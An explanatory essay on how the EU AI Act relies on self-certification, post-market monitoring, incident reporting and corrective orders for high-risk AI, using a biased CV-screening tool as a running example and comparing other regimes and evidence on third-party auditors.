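# Post-market monitoring, corrective orders and risk information sharing in product-safety regulation of AI

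## Product-safety regulation of AI and its reliance on control after release

Product-safety law sets requirements that goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices must meet before they can be sold, and it holds the manufacturer responsible for meeting them. Public authorities then police the products on sale. In 2024 the European Union extended this kind of law to artificial intelligence with Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the AI Act. For most uses that the Act lists as high-risk, the company that builds a system also certifies it, and no outsider has to examine it before release. Protection therefore depends heavily on what happens after release. The company has to monitor how its system performs in use (post-market monitoring) and report serious harm, and authorities need to be able to make it repair the system, stop supplying it or recall it.

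### How European product-safety law works

Most EU laws on particular kinds of product follow a common scheme from 2008, the New Legislative Framework. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) describes its two founding texts. Regulation 765/2008 organises accreditation, in which one public body in each country checks the competence of the private firms that assess products. Decision 768/2008 is a template from which EU law-makers copy definitions, the duties of manufacturers and sellers, and a menu of eight assessment procedures, lettered A to H. The procedures differ mainly in how much an outside assessor has to do.

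The legal requirements are broad. The AI Act, for instance, requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and "sufficiently representative" training data, but sets no figure for either. European standardisation organisations fill in the detail by writing harmonised standards. Once the European Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a manufacturer that follows the standard enjoys a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities start by assuming the product meets the requirements the standard covers. Manufacturers may depart from the standard, but they must then document how they met the requirements by other means.

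Before release, the product undergoes a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the requirements. The manufacturer then signs an EU declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. The mark records the manufacturer's own statement that the product complies with EU law, though it is easy to misread as a seal of approval. An outside assessor's identification number follows the mark only if one took part in the assessment.

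National authorities carry out market surveillance, meaning checks and measures on products already on the market. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), they examine documents and, where appropriate, test samples in a laboratory. They cannot check everything, so they choose by risk, considering likely hazards, a company's past record and any complaints. Most products reach buyers without any public official having checked them, which lets goods circulate quickly through a market of 27 countries but makes the scheme depend heavily on finding unsafe products later.

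### What the AI Act took over

The AI Act copies this design closely. According to Jacobs and colleagues, the Commission chose it because AI was going into products that already had their own safety laws, and it wanted to spare manufacturers two separate assessments of the same product. An AI system that serves as a safety component of a lift or a medical device therefore goes through the assessment procedure already prescribed by the safety law for that product.

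Such systems fall under the existing product laws listed in Annex I of the Act, and they count as high-risk only if the product needs an outside assessment. Annex III defines the other group of high-risk systems by use: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Some products, including cars and (since July 2026) machinery, stay almost entirely under their own laws.

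Annex III extends product-safety law beyond harm to health and safety to cover harm to fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. Such harm can be harder to notice than a fire caused by a faulty toaster, because a job applicant who was ranked unfairly receives a rejection e-mail that looks like any other.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the amended text article by article. The requirements for high-risk systems (Articles 8 to 15) concern risk management, data quality, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for users, human oversight, and accuracy and security. Four kinds of actor matter most:

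- The provider develops the system, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market under its own name. Most of the duties fall on the provider.
- The deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its own work, such as an employer, a bank or a hospital.
- A notified body is an independent assessor that an EU country has designated to carry out external certification, which only some classes of system need.
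- The market surveillance authority is the national body that checks systems on the market and can order changes. For certain systems the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, takes its place.

### A CV-screening tool and the feedback loop

Suppose a company sells a tool that reads CVs and scores every applicant, and 300 employers in several EU countries use it. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of high-risk AI, and Annex III covers systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates. The Act exempts minor aids, such as a program that performs a narrow procedural task, but the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and scoring individual applicants is profiling.

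The company itself certifies the tool. Under Annex VI, it checks that its quality management system meets the Act's rules, checks its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plans match that documentation. It then signs the declaration, which makes it responsible for compliance. It also adds a digital CE mark, registers the tool in an EU database and keeps the paperwork for ten years.

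Suppose the tool has learned from past hiring decisions to mark down CVs with a gap of a year or more. Women take more career breaks to care for children, so the tool lowers their scores more often. Nobody at the company intended this, and its tests before release did not reveal it. Protection then depends on a loop of seven steps.

First, to detect problems, the provider must collect and review data on the tool's performance (Article 72), and employers must monitor it as the instructions describe (Article 26). Providers must then report any serious incident to the authority, normally within 15 days (Article 73). Serious incidents include breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, which can cover sex discrimination in hiring. After reporting, the provider must investigate the cause, and it may not alter the tool in a way that could compromise the evidence without first informing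 the authority. The authority can also open its own evaluation.

Under the EU AI Act, a provider with reason to think that its system breaks the rules must immediately bring it into line, withdraw it, disable it or recall it (Article 20). If the provider fails to act, the market surveillance authority can order these steps (Article 79). Providers can be fined for breaches. The provider must also inform employers that use the system, and the authority must alert the Commission and the other member states if the problem crosses borders.

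The last step is updating the requirements. The provider must use what it has learned to update its risk management. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list (Article 7). If a system failed because a harmonised standard was defective, the Commission can also start a procedure against the standard (Article 81). If the standard were improved, the next company to build a CV screener would have to test for career gaps before release to get the presumption of conformity.

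### The argument for light checks before release

One can write out the reasoning behind this design as seven premises.

1. Someone notices the fault once the system is in use.
2. Whoever notices it reports it to a body that can act.
3. The authority can verify the fault, and has the powers and the staff to do something about it.
4. The provider can repair the system, or remove it from every place where people use it.
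5. Sanctions make compliance worth the provider's while.
6. The lessons reach other providers, deployers and the people who write the rules.
7. The harm that occurs before correction is tolerable.

If all seven hold, a thorough outside examination before release adds too little safety, for most systems, to justify its cost and delay.

There are good reasons to rely on control after release. An assessor who examines the CV tool in the spring sees one version running on test data, but not how it treats the applicants of 300 employers or what the autumn update will do. Some faults appear only in use, and certification cannot prevent those. Assessors with the right skills may also be scarce. The Commission can extend external certification to the classes of system that providers now certify themselves, but under Article 43(6) it must first consider how well self-certification has prevented harm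 and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The legislature therefore treated light checks before release as a choice that could be reversed on the evidence.

Five of the premises (1, 2, 3, 4 and 6) describe things that have to happen to a particular fault. Premise 5 concerns motive and takes effect through the others, because a provider that expects a fine for not reporting faults is more likely to look for them and report them. Premise 7 is a judgement about values, and it is the hardest to accept where fundamental rights are concerned. If a woman lost a job because of the CV tool in March, she does not get it back when the provider corrects the scoring in October. One of Article 7's criteria for adding new uses to the high-risk list is how easily people can reverse a system's outcomes. The article does not let an outcome count as easy to reverse if it damages people's health, safety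 or fundamental rights.

Defenders of relying on control after release can argue that some irreversible harm is tolerable, since courts can award compensation, and that external certification would also miss some faults. The useful comparison is how much harm remains with and without external certification, which depends on how well monitoring and correction after release work.

### Why the links multiply

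The five premises about events form a chain. The fault disappears from this tool and from others like it only if someone notices it, someone reports it, the authority verifies it, the provider corrects it everywhere and the lesson spreads. If each of these happens with a probability of 80%, independently of the rest, the chance that all five happen is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

To illustrate with hypothetical figures, if each of the five links in the chain works 80% of the time, the whole chain works about 33% of the time. At 90% per link, the result is 59%. Each link would have to work nearly 96% of the time for the whole chain to reach 80%. The chain also can't be more reliable than its weakest link. If authorities verify only a fifth of the faults that reach them, the whole chain works at most 20% of the time, even if every other link is perfect.

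An authority is more likely to learn of a fault if it can hear from others besides the provider. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act may complain to the authority. The European Union's market surveillance rules require authorities to take complaints and media reports into account when they decide what to check. Employers have their own duty to report. In the simple model, the authority learns of a fault through the provider with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. If complaints independently bring in half of all faults, the probability rises to 1 − (0.36 × 0.5), or 82%. If journalists also uncover 30%, it reaches 87%, and the result for the whole chain rises from 33% to about 45%.

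Reporting more faults to the authority would not raise the total much further. Even if every fault reached it, the three remaining links, each succeeding 80% of the time, would limit the total to 51%. Newspaper reports can help an understaffed authority decide where to look, but it would still lack engineers.

The chain can also be shorter. A provider that discovers the bias can correct its tool without waiting for an order, and an employer with reason to think the tool presents a risk must suspend its use. A willing provider needs only two links, notice and repair, to fix its own product, which gives 64%. The long chain applies when the provider is reluctant or never looked for the bias.

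Independence is a strong assumption too. If some faults are easier than others at every stage, successes cluster and the chain succeeds more than 33% of the time. At the extreme, a fault that passes one link passes them all, and the chain does as well as a single link. With parallel routes, clustering lowers the chance of catching a fault. Complaints add little if they miss the same faults that the provider misses, and with the CV tool they probably would, because a rejected applicant sees only one decision and can't compare it with others. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, which should help somewhat. A journalist who sent in pairs of CVs, identical except for the gap, would have a better chance of exposing the fault.

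The same arithmetic bears on premise 7. Let *q* be the chance that the loop removes a fault, *T* the number of weeks it takes, and *L* the number of weeks the fault lasts if the loop fails. The expected duration of the harm is then

*qT* + (1 − *q*)*L*.

If *T* is 26 weeks and *L* is 260, the expected duration is about 183 weeks when *q* is 33%. Halving the time to correction shortens this by only about four weeks, because most of the harm comes from faults that nobody ever corrects. When *q* is 80%, the expected duration falls to 73 weeks. An outside assessor who stops 40% of such faults before release would prevent an average of about 73 weeks of harm per fault if the loop succeeds a third of the time, but about 29 weeks if it succeeds 80% of the time. The case for self-certification is therefore weaker when the loop is less reliable, and nobody can settle it without knowing how well the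 individual links perform.

### When the duties apply

The post-market control loop has not yet started for high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the main duties six days before many of them were due to begin. According to its recitals, the duties were postponed because harmonised standards, national authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment were late.

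| Date | What applies from that date |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and most of the prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on notified bodies, general-purpose AI models and governance; most rules on penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | All provisions without a date of their own, including Articles 72 and 73 |
| 2 December 2027 | Classification, requirements and duties for Annex III systems, such as the CV tool |
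| 2 August 2028 | The same for Annex I systems, such as AI in medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

On paper, the articles on post-market monitoring (72) and incident reporting (73) have applied since 2 August 2026. Article 113, which sets the dates, delays only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, and these two articles are in a later chapter. But both place duties on providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk are in Article 6, which is in the delayed Section 1. Annex III does not make systems high-risk independently, since its heading refers back to Article 6. Until December 2027, then, the two duties are in force but have no systems to apply to. The date for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, 2 September 2027, suggests that the legislature understood it this way.

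Anyone may already complain under Article 85, and Article 79 covers any AI system that presents a risk. But an authority that investigated the CV tool today could enforce few AI Act duties against it, and would have to leave the matter largely to equality and data-protection law. The Act has therefore produced no record of how the loop performs for high-risk systems, so evidence has to come from older regimes, such as those for medical devices, vehicles, consumer goods and personal data.

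Many systems will remain exempt even after the duties begin. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly from then on. Otherwise they are exempt from all of "this Regulation" except the prohibitions, including the rules on monitoring, incident reporting and certification. The European Union explained in a recital to the Omnibus that the exemption applies to the "type and model" of a system. If the company sells one licence for its CV tool in November 2027, it can still sell the same version to new employers in 2031 without taking on any high-risk duties.

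How long this exemption lasts for software depends on what counts as a significant change. The Act does not define that term, though it does define a different one, "substantial modification". A new colour scheme surely does not qualify and a new scoring model probably does, but monthly retraining on fresh data could be judged either way. The rule also gives providers a reason to leave faults alone. If removing the bias against career gaps means redesigning how the tool scores people, the repair may end the exemption and make the provider subject to the whole Act.

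Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. An unchanged CV tool would come under the Act on that date if the company markets it to city councils, but not if the company markets it only to private employers. The Act defines intended use as the use the provider states in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, so the company has some say in whether the deadline applies to its tool.

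## Who certifies: the provider or an outside assessor

Under Article 43 of the AI Act, providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves for nearly all the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. External certification applies to some biometric systems and to AI in products whose safety laws already require an outside assessor.

### The routes in Article 43

Annex III groups the uses it covers under eight points. Points 2 to 8 include critical infrastructure, employment, justice and elections. Providers of systems under these points must certify the systems themselves and cannot use a notified body instead. They may hire a private auditor, but the auditor's report does not replace their own declaration.

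Point 1 covers biometrics: identifying people at a distance, sorting them by sensitive traits and recognising their emotions. As the amended text in Osborne Clarke's copy sets out, a provider that has followed harmonised standards in full may choose between self-certification and a notified body. It must use a notified body in any of these situations:

- No harmonised standards exist, and neither do common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission can issue in place of missing standards.
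- Standards exist, but the provider has followed them only in part or not at all.
- Common specifications exist, but the provider has not followed them.
- The Commission has published a standard with a restriction. The notified body then assesses only the restricted part.

When there is no standard, the provider of an emotion-recognition system needs an outside assessor, called a notified body, but the provider of a CV screener does not, even though both would have to decide for themselves what "appropriate" accuracy means. Once standards for biometrics are complete, a provider that follows them can do without a notified body. If the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority or an EU institution, a market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

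The two procedures also differ after the initial assessment. A notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, then returns for periodic audits, during which it can test the AI system again. Its certificate lasts at most four years for Annex III systems and five for Annex I systems, and the body can suspend or withdraw it earlier. Jacobs and colleagues point out that under self-certification, the provider checks its own quality management once and the procedure provides for no later surveillance. A self-certified provider must repeat the assessment only after a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the start do not count as substantial.

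Jacobs and colleagues also mapped the procedures that product laws prescribe for AI in lifts, toys, medical devices and other goods, and found that many let an assessor examine a product without auditing the manufacturer's quality management. That may be enough for a lift cable, but they argue that a single inspection of software that changes after release is inconclusive unless someone also examines how the company handles changes. They also warned that the Commission's Omnibus proposal would create the opposite gap by letting an assessor, in some cases, audit the organisation without testing the AI system. The final text avoids both gaps by adding the audit of quality management and keeping the technical checks.

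Some product laws, such as those for toys and certain boats, let a manufacturer skip the outside assessor (the notified body) if it follows harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer keeps this option only if it has also followed standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements. The European Union explained in a recital to the Omnibus that including high-risk AI in a product does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to use a notified body.

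The EU's Medical Devices Regulation waives the outside assessment for most custom-made devices, including some in its highest risk class. Without that assessment, the AI in them does not count as high-risk under the AI Act and is not subject to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made software that informs treatment decisions, where an error could kill the patient.

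### The AI Office and general-purpose models

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has supervised AI systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. If such a system is high-risk and needs external certification, Article 75(1e) makes the AI Office responsible for the assessment. The Commission must delegate the work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, and it can withdraw the delegation from a body that performs badly. The provider pays the notified body directly.

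This new responsibility is narrow. For systems built on a company's own model, AI in Annex I products stays with national authorities, and under Annex III only biometric systems may need a notified body. The typical case would be a model developer that builds an emotion-recognition service on its own model. If a model developer sells a CV screener built on its own model, the AI Office will supervise the screener after release, but the developer will certify it.

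General-purpose AI models need no certificate, because the Act defines conformity assessment as a check against the requirements for high-risk systems, and a model on its own is not such a system. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate and reduce those risks, secure the model and report serious incidents, but no notified body examines the model before release. "External certification for severe risks" therefore only partly describes the Act, since external certification does not cover the most capable models or AI that acts as a safety component in a city's water supply, which its provider certifies under point 2.

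### Declaring a system not high-risk

A provider can avoid certification altogether by concluding that its system is not high-risk, even though Annex III lists its use. Article 6(3) allows this if the system poses no significant risk of harm and does at least one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a human has already completed, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or prepare for an assessment that someone else makes.

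The provider makes this judgement itself, and nobody has to approve it. The provider must write down its reasons before release, show them to an authority on request, and register the system in the EU database. The Omnibus shortened the required database entry.

The Commission published draft guidelines on which AI systems count as high-risk on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the Act's deadline. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, say the guidelines are not strictly binding but expect them to influence regulators.

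Suppose the company from the earlier example declares its CV-scoring tool "merely preparatory" because a recruiter makes every final decision. The Commission rejects that argument in its draft guidelines. It writes that keeping a person in the process "has no effect on the classification", because it does not change what the system is for (quoted in Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high risk AI system*, 2026). The recruiter's role can at most help to show that the task is procedural or preparatory.

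The exemption would not apply here. If a recruiter receives 500 applications and opens only the 30 with the highest scores, the tool has in effect decided the other 470. The tool also profiles people, which rules out the exemption whatever the recruiter does. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* concludes that this rule alone excludes a substantial proportion of personnel software from the exemption, since most of it processes personal data to evaluate individuals.

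The company could instead change the product so that it only copies dates and qualifications from each CV into a uniform table. That version would have a good claim to the exemption, because ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high risk AI systems* lists document classification and the reorganisation of information among the Commission's examples of preparatory work. Selling the formatting tool and the scoring tool as two products would not work because, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the exemption does not apply to part of a larger system whose joint output materially influences a decision about an individual.

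The difficult cases lie in between. Checking whether a warehouse applicant holds a forklift licence looks procedural, but a filter that decides whether the applicant has "relevant experience" is evaluating the person, even if it only produces a yes or no.

If the company keeps scoring applicants and files the declaration anyway, Article 80 lets the market surveillance authority overturn the company's classification. An authority with sufficient reason to think the tool is high-risk must evaluate the classification. If it finds the company was wrong, it must order the company to bring the tool into line with the Act by a deadline it sets. The company has to correct the tool everywhere in the EU, and it faces fines and restrictions on sale if it misses the deadline. It also faces a fine if the authority establishes that it misclassified the tool to get around the requirements.

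This leaves companies an incentive to claim that a tool is not high-risk. A company that made a defensible mistake and corrects it on time pays no fine under Article 80, and until then it has saved the cost of compliance. It also had no duty to monitor the tool or report serious incidents, so the authority would probably have to learn of the problem from the database, a complaint or the press. The written assessment offers some protection, because a company that described a scoring tool as a document sorter has created a written record that can be used against it.

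### How other laws divide the work

Other laws divide certification differently between providers and outside assessors. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 sets security requirements for connected hardware and software, most of which apply from December 2027. The US National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act dates from 1966. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence in March 2026.

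| Law | Who checks before release | Main powers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex III | The provider; a notified body for some biometric systems | Orders to correct, withdraw or recall; fines |
| Cyber Resilience Act | The manufacturer for ordinary products; an outside assessor for some "important" and all "critical" ones | Duty to fix security flaws during a support period; orders, recall and fines |
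| US vehicle law | The manufacturer, for every vehicle | Government tests and defect investigations; recall orders |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | The company itself; outside certification is voluntary | Ministry investigations; orders to stop or correct |
| Vietnam's AI law | The provider; an outside assessor for high-risk systems on a government list | Incident reporting, inspections, suspension and recall |

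The Cyber Resilience Act grades products most finely. Makers of password managers and browsers, which belong to the lower class of important products, may certify their own products only if they follow harmonised standards, common specifications or a recognised certification scheme. Makers of firewalls, which belong to the upper class, always need an outside assessment. For critical products such as smartcards, the Commission can require a European security certificate. The lower class works like the AI Act's biometric route, so a password manager with no standard to follow needs an outside assessment, while a CV screener in the same position under the AI Act does not.

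American carmakers certify every vehicle themselves, and no official approves a model before it goes on sale. Two features make up for this. Many federal standards prescribe measurable tests, such as those for stopping distance and crash performance, so the regulator can buy a car from a dealer and check the maker's certification. The regulator can also order a recall for a safety defect that no standard covers. Article 82 of the AI Act gives European authorities a comparable power over systems that comply with the rules but still present a risk. However, the AI Act lacks measurable tests, at least until harmonised standards supply them.

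South Korea's law requires a company to consider in advance whether its system is "high-impact", a category that includes hiring, and lets it ask the science ministry to confirm the answer. Some other jurisdictions require outside certification, while South Korea's law only urges companies to obtain it. However, the law directs public bodies to give preference to certified products, which gives companies that want to sell to them an incentive to get certified.

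In Vietnam, the provider classifies its own system as high, medium or low risk and must notify the ministry before a high- or medium-risk system is used. The government lists the high-risk systems that need an outside certificate, and can extend the list without changing the statute. Both Asian laws are too new to show whether their powers to act after a system's release compensate for light checks before it. Only the American vehicle regime has a long record, and most of that record concerns recalls.

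### When a check before release beats a penalty afterwards

The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares two ways of making companies careful: making them pay for harm after it happens, and imposing safety rules that apply whether or not harm happens.

Suppose a company spends *x* on care, harm then occurs with probability *p*(*x*), and the harm amounts to *h*. The best level of care for society minimises

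*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*.

If the company always has to pay for the harm in full, it faces this same sum and chooses the right level of care without any regulator. But if victims sue successfully only with probability *q*, and the company owns assets worth *y*, it minimises

*x* + *q* · *p*(*x*) · min(*h*, *y*).

Suppose a bias test costs €50,000 and cuts the chance of a €5 million harm from 10% to 2%. The test prevents an expected €400,000 of harm, so the company should run it. But if only one case in ten leads to a successful claim, the test saves the company just €40,000, so the company will skip it. The same happens if every victim sues but the company has only €500,000 to lose.

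Shavell identified four factors that decide which method works better.

- **Differences in knowledge.** A company usually knows more than a regulator about its own risks and the cost of reducing them. This favours penalties after harm, because a general rule will be too strict for some companies and too lax for others.
- **Inability to pay.** A company that could not pay for the worst outcome has too little reason to prevent it. This favours rules before harm.
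- **Escape from suit.** Victims may not know who harmed them, may each have lost too little to sue, or may be unable to prove the cause. This also favours rules before harm.
- **Administrative cost.** Courts deal only with harm that has happened, while checks before release cost money for every product, including safe ones. This favours penalties after harm.

He concluded that the best policy generally combines the two. The AI Act also combines them, since even a self-certified provider has to meet requirements before release. Article 43 determines whether anyone besides the provider verifies that it has met them.

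On these criteria, the CV screener is a stronger candidate for external certification than its place in Article 43 suggests. Rejected applicants rarely know that a tool marked them down, and a small software firm could not compensate thousands of them. Public enforcement partly makes up for this, because an authority can act without any victim going to court. But the authority has to find the fault first, and unless it has its own sources of information, a provider that is likely to escape being sued is also likely to escape enforcement.

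*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a formal model of an AI vendor and its customer. The vendor chooses how open to make its system to inspection and how much to spend on reducing harm, and it pays penalties only if evidence of harm emerges. It makes the system only as open as buyers require. Customers who would find it costly to switch suppliers also monitor less, which makes evidence even scarcer. In the worked example, the chance of harm starts at 60%. With locked-in customers and no independent audit, the vendor reduces it only to 37%. With easier switching it falls to 27%, and with strong independent audit rights as well, it falls to zero. The figures come from illustrative parameters, so only their order applies to real markets. The model also assumes that auditors look for the truth.

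The remaining question is whether the harm before correction is tolerable, as the argument for light checks needs it to be. Suppose, again hypothetically, that one tool in ten has a serious fault, that an outside assessor finds 40% of such faults, and that the assessment costs €100,000. Leaving aside the cost of delay, the assessment is worth its price if a fault does more than

€100,000 ÷ (0.1 × 0.4) = €2.5 million

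of harm before someone corrects it. If each of the CV tool's 300 employers receives 1,000 applications a month, and the tool wrongly screens out 1% of applicants for six months, it harms 18,000 people. The assessment then pays for itself if losing a fair chance at a job costs the average victim more than about €140. With two employers instead of 300, the threshold is over €20,000. Article 43 takes no account of such differences in scale, since it assigns the procedure by type of use.

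Irreversible harm is harder to fit into this calculation. Annex III includes systems that rank emergency calls, and unless such a system also counts as a medical device, its provider certifies it. If the system gives low priority to the heart attack symptoms that are more common in women, some callers will die before anyone notices the pattern and corrects it. In Shavell's framework, a death counts as a very large sum of money, which strengthens the case for checks beforehand because few companies could pay it.

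Article 60 of the AI Act allows a provider to test a high-risk system on real cases before release only if people can effectively reverse and disregard its outputs. That condition no longer applies once the provider has signed its declaration and put the system on the market.

If the new system ranks calls better than tired dispatchers do, waiting for an outside assessor also causes deaths every month, and those deaths are just as irreversible. Harm before correction can therefore be tolerable for an emergency-call system, but only if someone has good evidence that the system beats current practice. Under self-certification, that evidence comes from the company that wants to sell the system. This seems a weak basis for releasing systems whose errors can kill, and an outside check seems worthwhile if the assessor is competent at finding faults.

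### Whether outside assessors find faults

The best experimental evidence on this question comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their emissions and report them to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the regulator, that changed this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The regulator assigned auditors to those plants at random, a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, and engineers re-measured a random sample of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

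Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the re-measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants they audited also cut emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

The experiment simultaneously changed how auditors were chosen, who paid them and how their results were checked, so it can't show which change mattered most. It does show that equally skilled auditors can produce nearly worthless or fairly reliable reports, depending on who hires them and whether anyone checks their work. If an assessor in the CV example found 10% of serious faults instead of 40%, the harm needed to justify its fee would rise from €2.5 million to €10 million.

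The AI Act's ordinary route looks more like the old arrangement in Gujarat, because the provider of a biometric system chooses and pays any notified body designated for such systems. The Act requires notified bodies to be independent and to tell one another which certificates they have refused, which makes it harder to shop around for a lenient one. But it has no routine programme for repeating their tests. The AI Office's route is closer to the reformed arrangement because the Commission entrusts the work to the notified body, although the provider still pays. Repeating an audit would also be harder for an AI system than for a chimney, because two engineers with the same probe should get similar readings, while two assessors could choose different measures of fairness and both be right.

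Even honest assessors can miss deliberate fraud. From 1997, the German notified body TÜV Rheinland assessed the quality management of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. For years PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. It knew when the inspectors were coming and hid the evidence. French officials uncovered the fraud at the factory in March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then, some 300,000 to 400,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants, and many later had surgery to remove them.

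PIP went into liquidation that year and could not compensate the victims, who sought damages from TÜV Rheinland instead. In 2017, in a case brought by one of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test the devices or examine the manufacturer's business records, though it had to act if evidence suggested that a device did not comply.

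PIP would have deceived the public under self-certification too, probably with less effort, so the case does not show that external certification is useless. TÜV Rheinland missed the fraud because it examined procedures and documents, at times the company knew in advance, while the fraud was in the product. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 therefore requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples.

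Annex VII of the AI Act provides for periodic audits and additional tests, but does not mention surprise visits. An AI provider could do what PIP did, submitting one version for certification and running another for its customers. This should be easier to catch than PIP was, because an assessor could, without warning, send test cases to the live system through an ordinary customer account and compare the answers with those of the version it certified.

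## Post-market monitoring by the provider

No outside assessor tests a self-certified system after release, so the provider is the first to be responsible for finding faults. Article 3(25) of the AI Act defines a post-market monitoring system as all the activities a provider carries out to collect and review experience from the use of its AI systems, in order to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action.

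Market surveillance, by contrast, is the work of public authorities. Medical-device law can confuse the two terms because it calls manufacturers' own monitoring "post-market surveillance". *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations* (2025), a set of recommendations from the European Society of Radiology, lists the problems this monitoring should detect in AI that reads scans: declining performance over time, missed lesions, poor results in particular groups of patients, and difficulty fitting the software into radiologists' routines.

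Monitoring also requires more than logging performance. A log might record that the CV-scoring tool gave an applicant 61 points. To monitor the tool, the company has to compare thousands of such records, find out whether applicants with career gaps score lower than otherwise similar applicants, and decide what to do if they do.

### What Articles 72 and 26 require

According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 72* page, a provider's monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks. The provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, so it cannot just wait for complaints. The purpose is to check that the system still meets the requirements for high-risk systems. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. Sensitive operational data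 held by the police is exempt.

The provider must write a monitoring plan and include it in the technical documentation. Since a self-certifying company checks that documentation itself, no outsider has to read the plan before release. Manufacturers that already have a monitoring plan under the safety law for their product may add the AI elements to it, as long as the protection is equivalent. Financial institutions have the same option for their credit-scoring and insurance systems.

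Article 72 does not specify what a plan should contain. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* (2026), which proposes a monitoring routine for heart devices, offers a sensible minimum: the performance measures, the subgroups to compare, the smallest sample that gives a stable estimate, how often to review the results, and the thresholds that trigger action. For the CV tool, the plan could require the company to check each month what percentage of applicants with and without a career gap the tool puts forward, and to investigate if the two figures differ by more than two percentage points. Without a threshold, the company could see a worrying figure every month and never have to decide whether to act.

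The UK government's guidance *Requirements of the manufacturer's PMS system* tells device manufacturers to collect safety information on similar devices, including those of competitors. Article 72 contains no such express duty, so the company need not investigate when a rival's CV screener is found to penalise career gaps.

Deployers hold much of the information that providers need. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out their duties:

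- They must monitor the system on the basis of the instructions for use and, where relevant, inform the provider.
- If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, they must tell the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and suspend use.
- If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.
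- They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, "to the extent such logs are under their control".

The first of these duties is only as useful as the provider's instructions. An HR department instructed to compare selection rates by sex every quarter has a clear task, but one instructed only to watch for unusual results can comply and learn nothing about career gaps. The limit on log-keeping also matters, because an employer may control no logs when the tool runs on the provider's servers.

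### The voluntary template

The original Article 72 required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans. The Omnibus replaced this requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin for Annex III systems. In a recital, the EU legislature explained that it wanted uniform rules of this kind only where they were strictly necessary, and that it wanted providers to be able to fit monitoring to their own organisation. These reasons have some merit, because a single template would have had to suit a CV screener, an exam-grading system and a lift, and a company can complete a template without learning anything about its product.

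The argument against this is that providers get less certainty, and authorities will receive plans they can't easily compare. In *Navigating uncharted waters*, a commentary on AI in radiology, Potočnik and Fujs (2025) argue that nobody yet knows what a good monitoring system looks like, or whether it should run continuously or at intervals. They expect providers to interpret the duty differently.

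Experience with medical devices supports both sides. The Dutch health inspectorate (IGJ) reported in its *Call to medical device manufacturers* (2024) that manufacturers often left out data sources that EU device law expressly requires, so binding content does not guarantee a good plan. But it also found that only a few plans set thresholds for action, and a compulsory field would at least have exposed that omission. A short binding list of elements, in whatever format the provider likes, would probably have kept most of the flexibility and dealt with the most common gap.

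### What monitoring can detect

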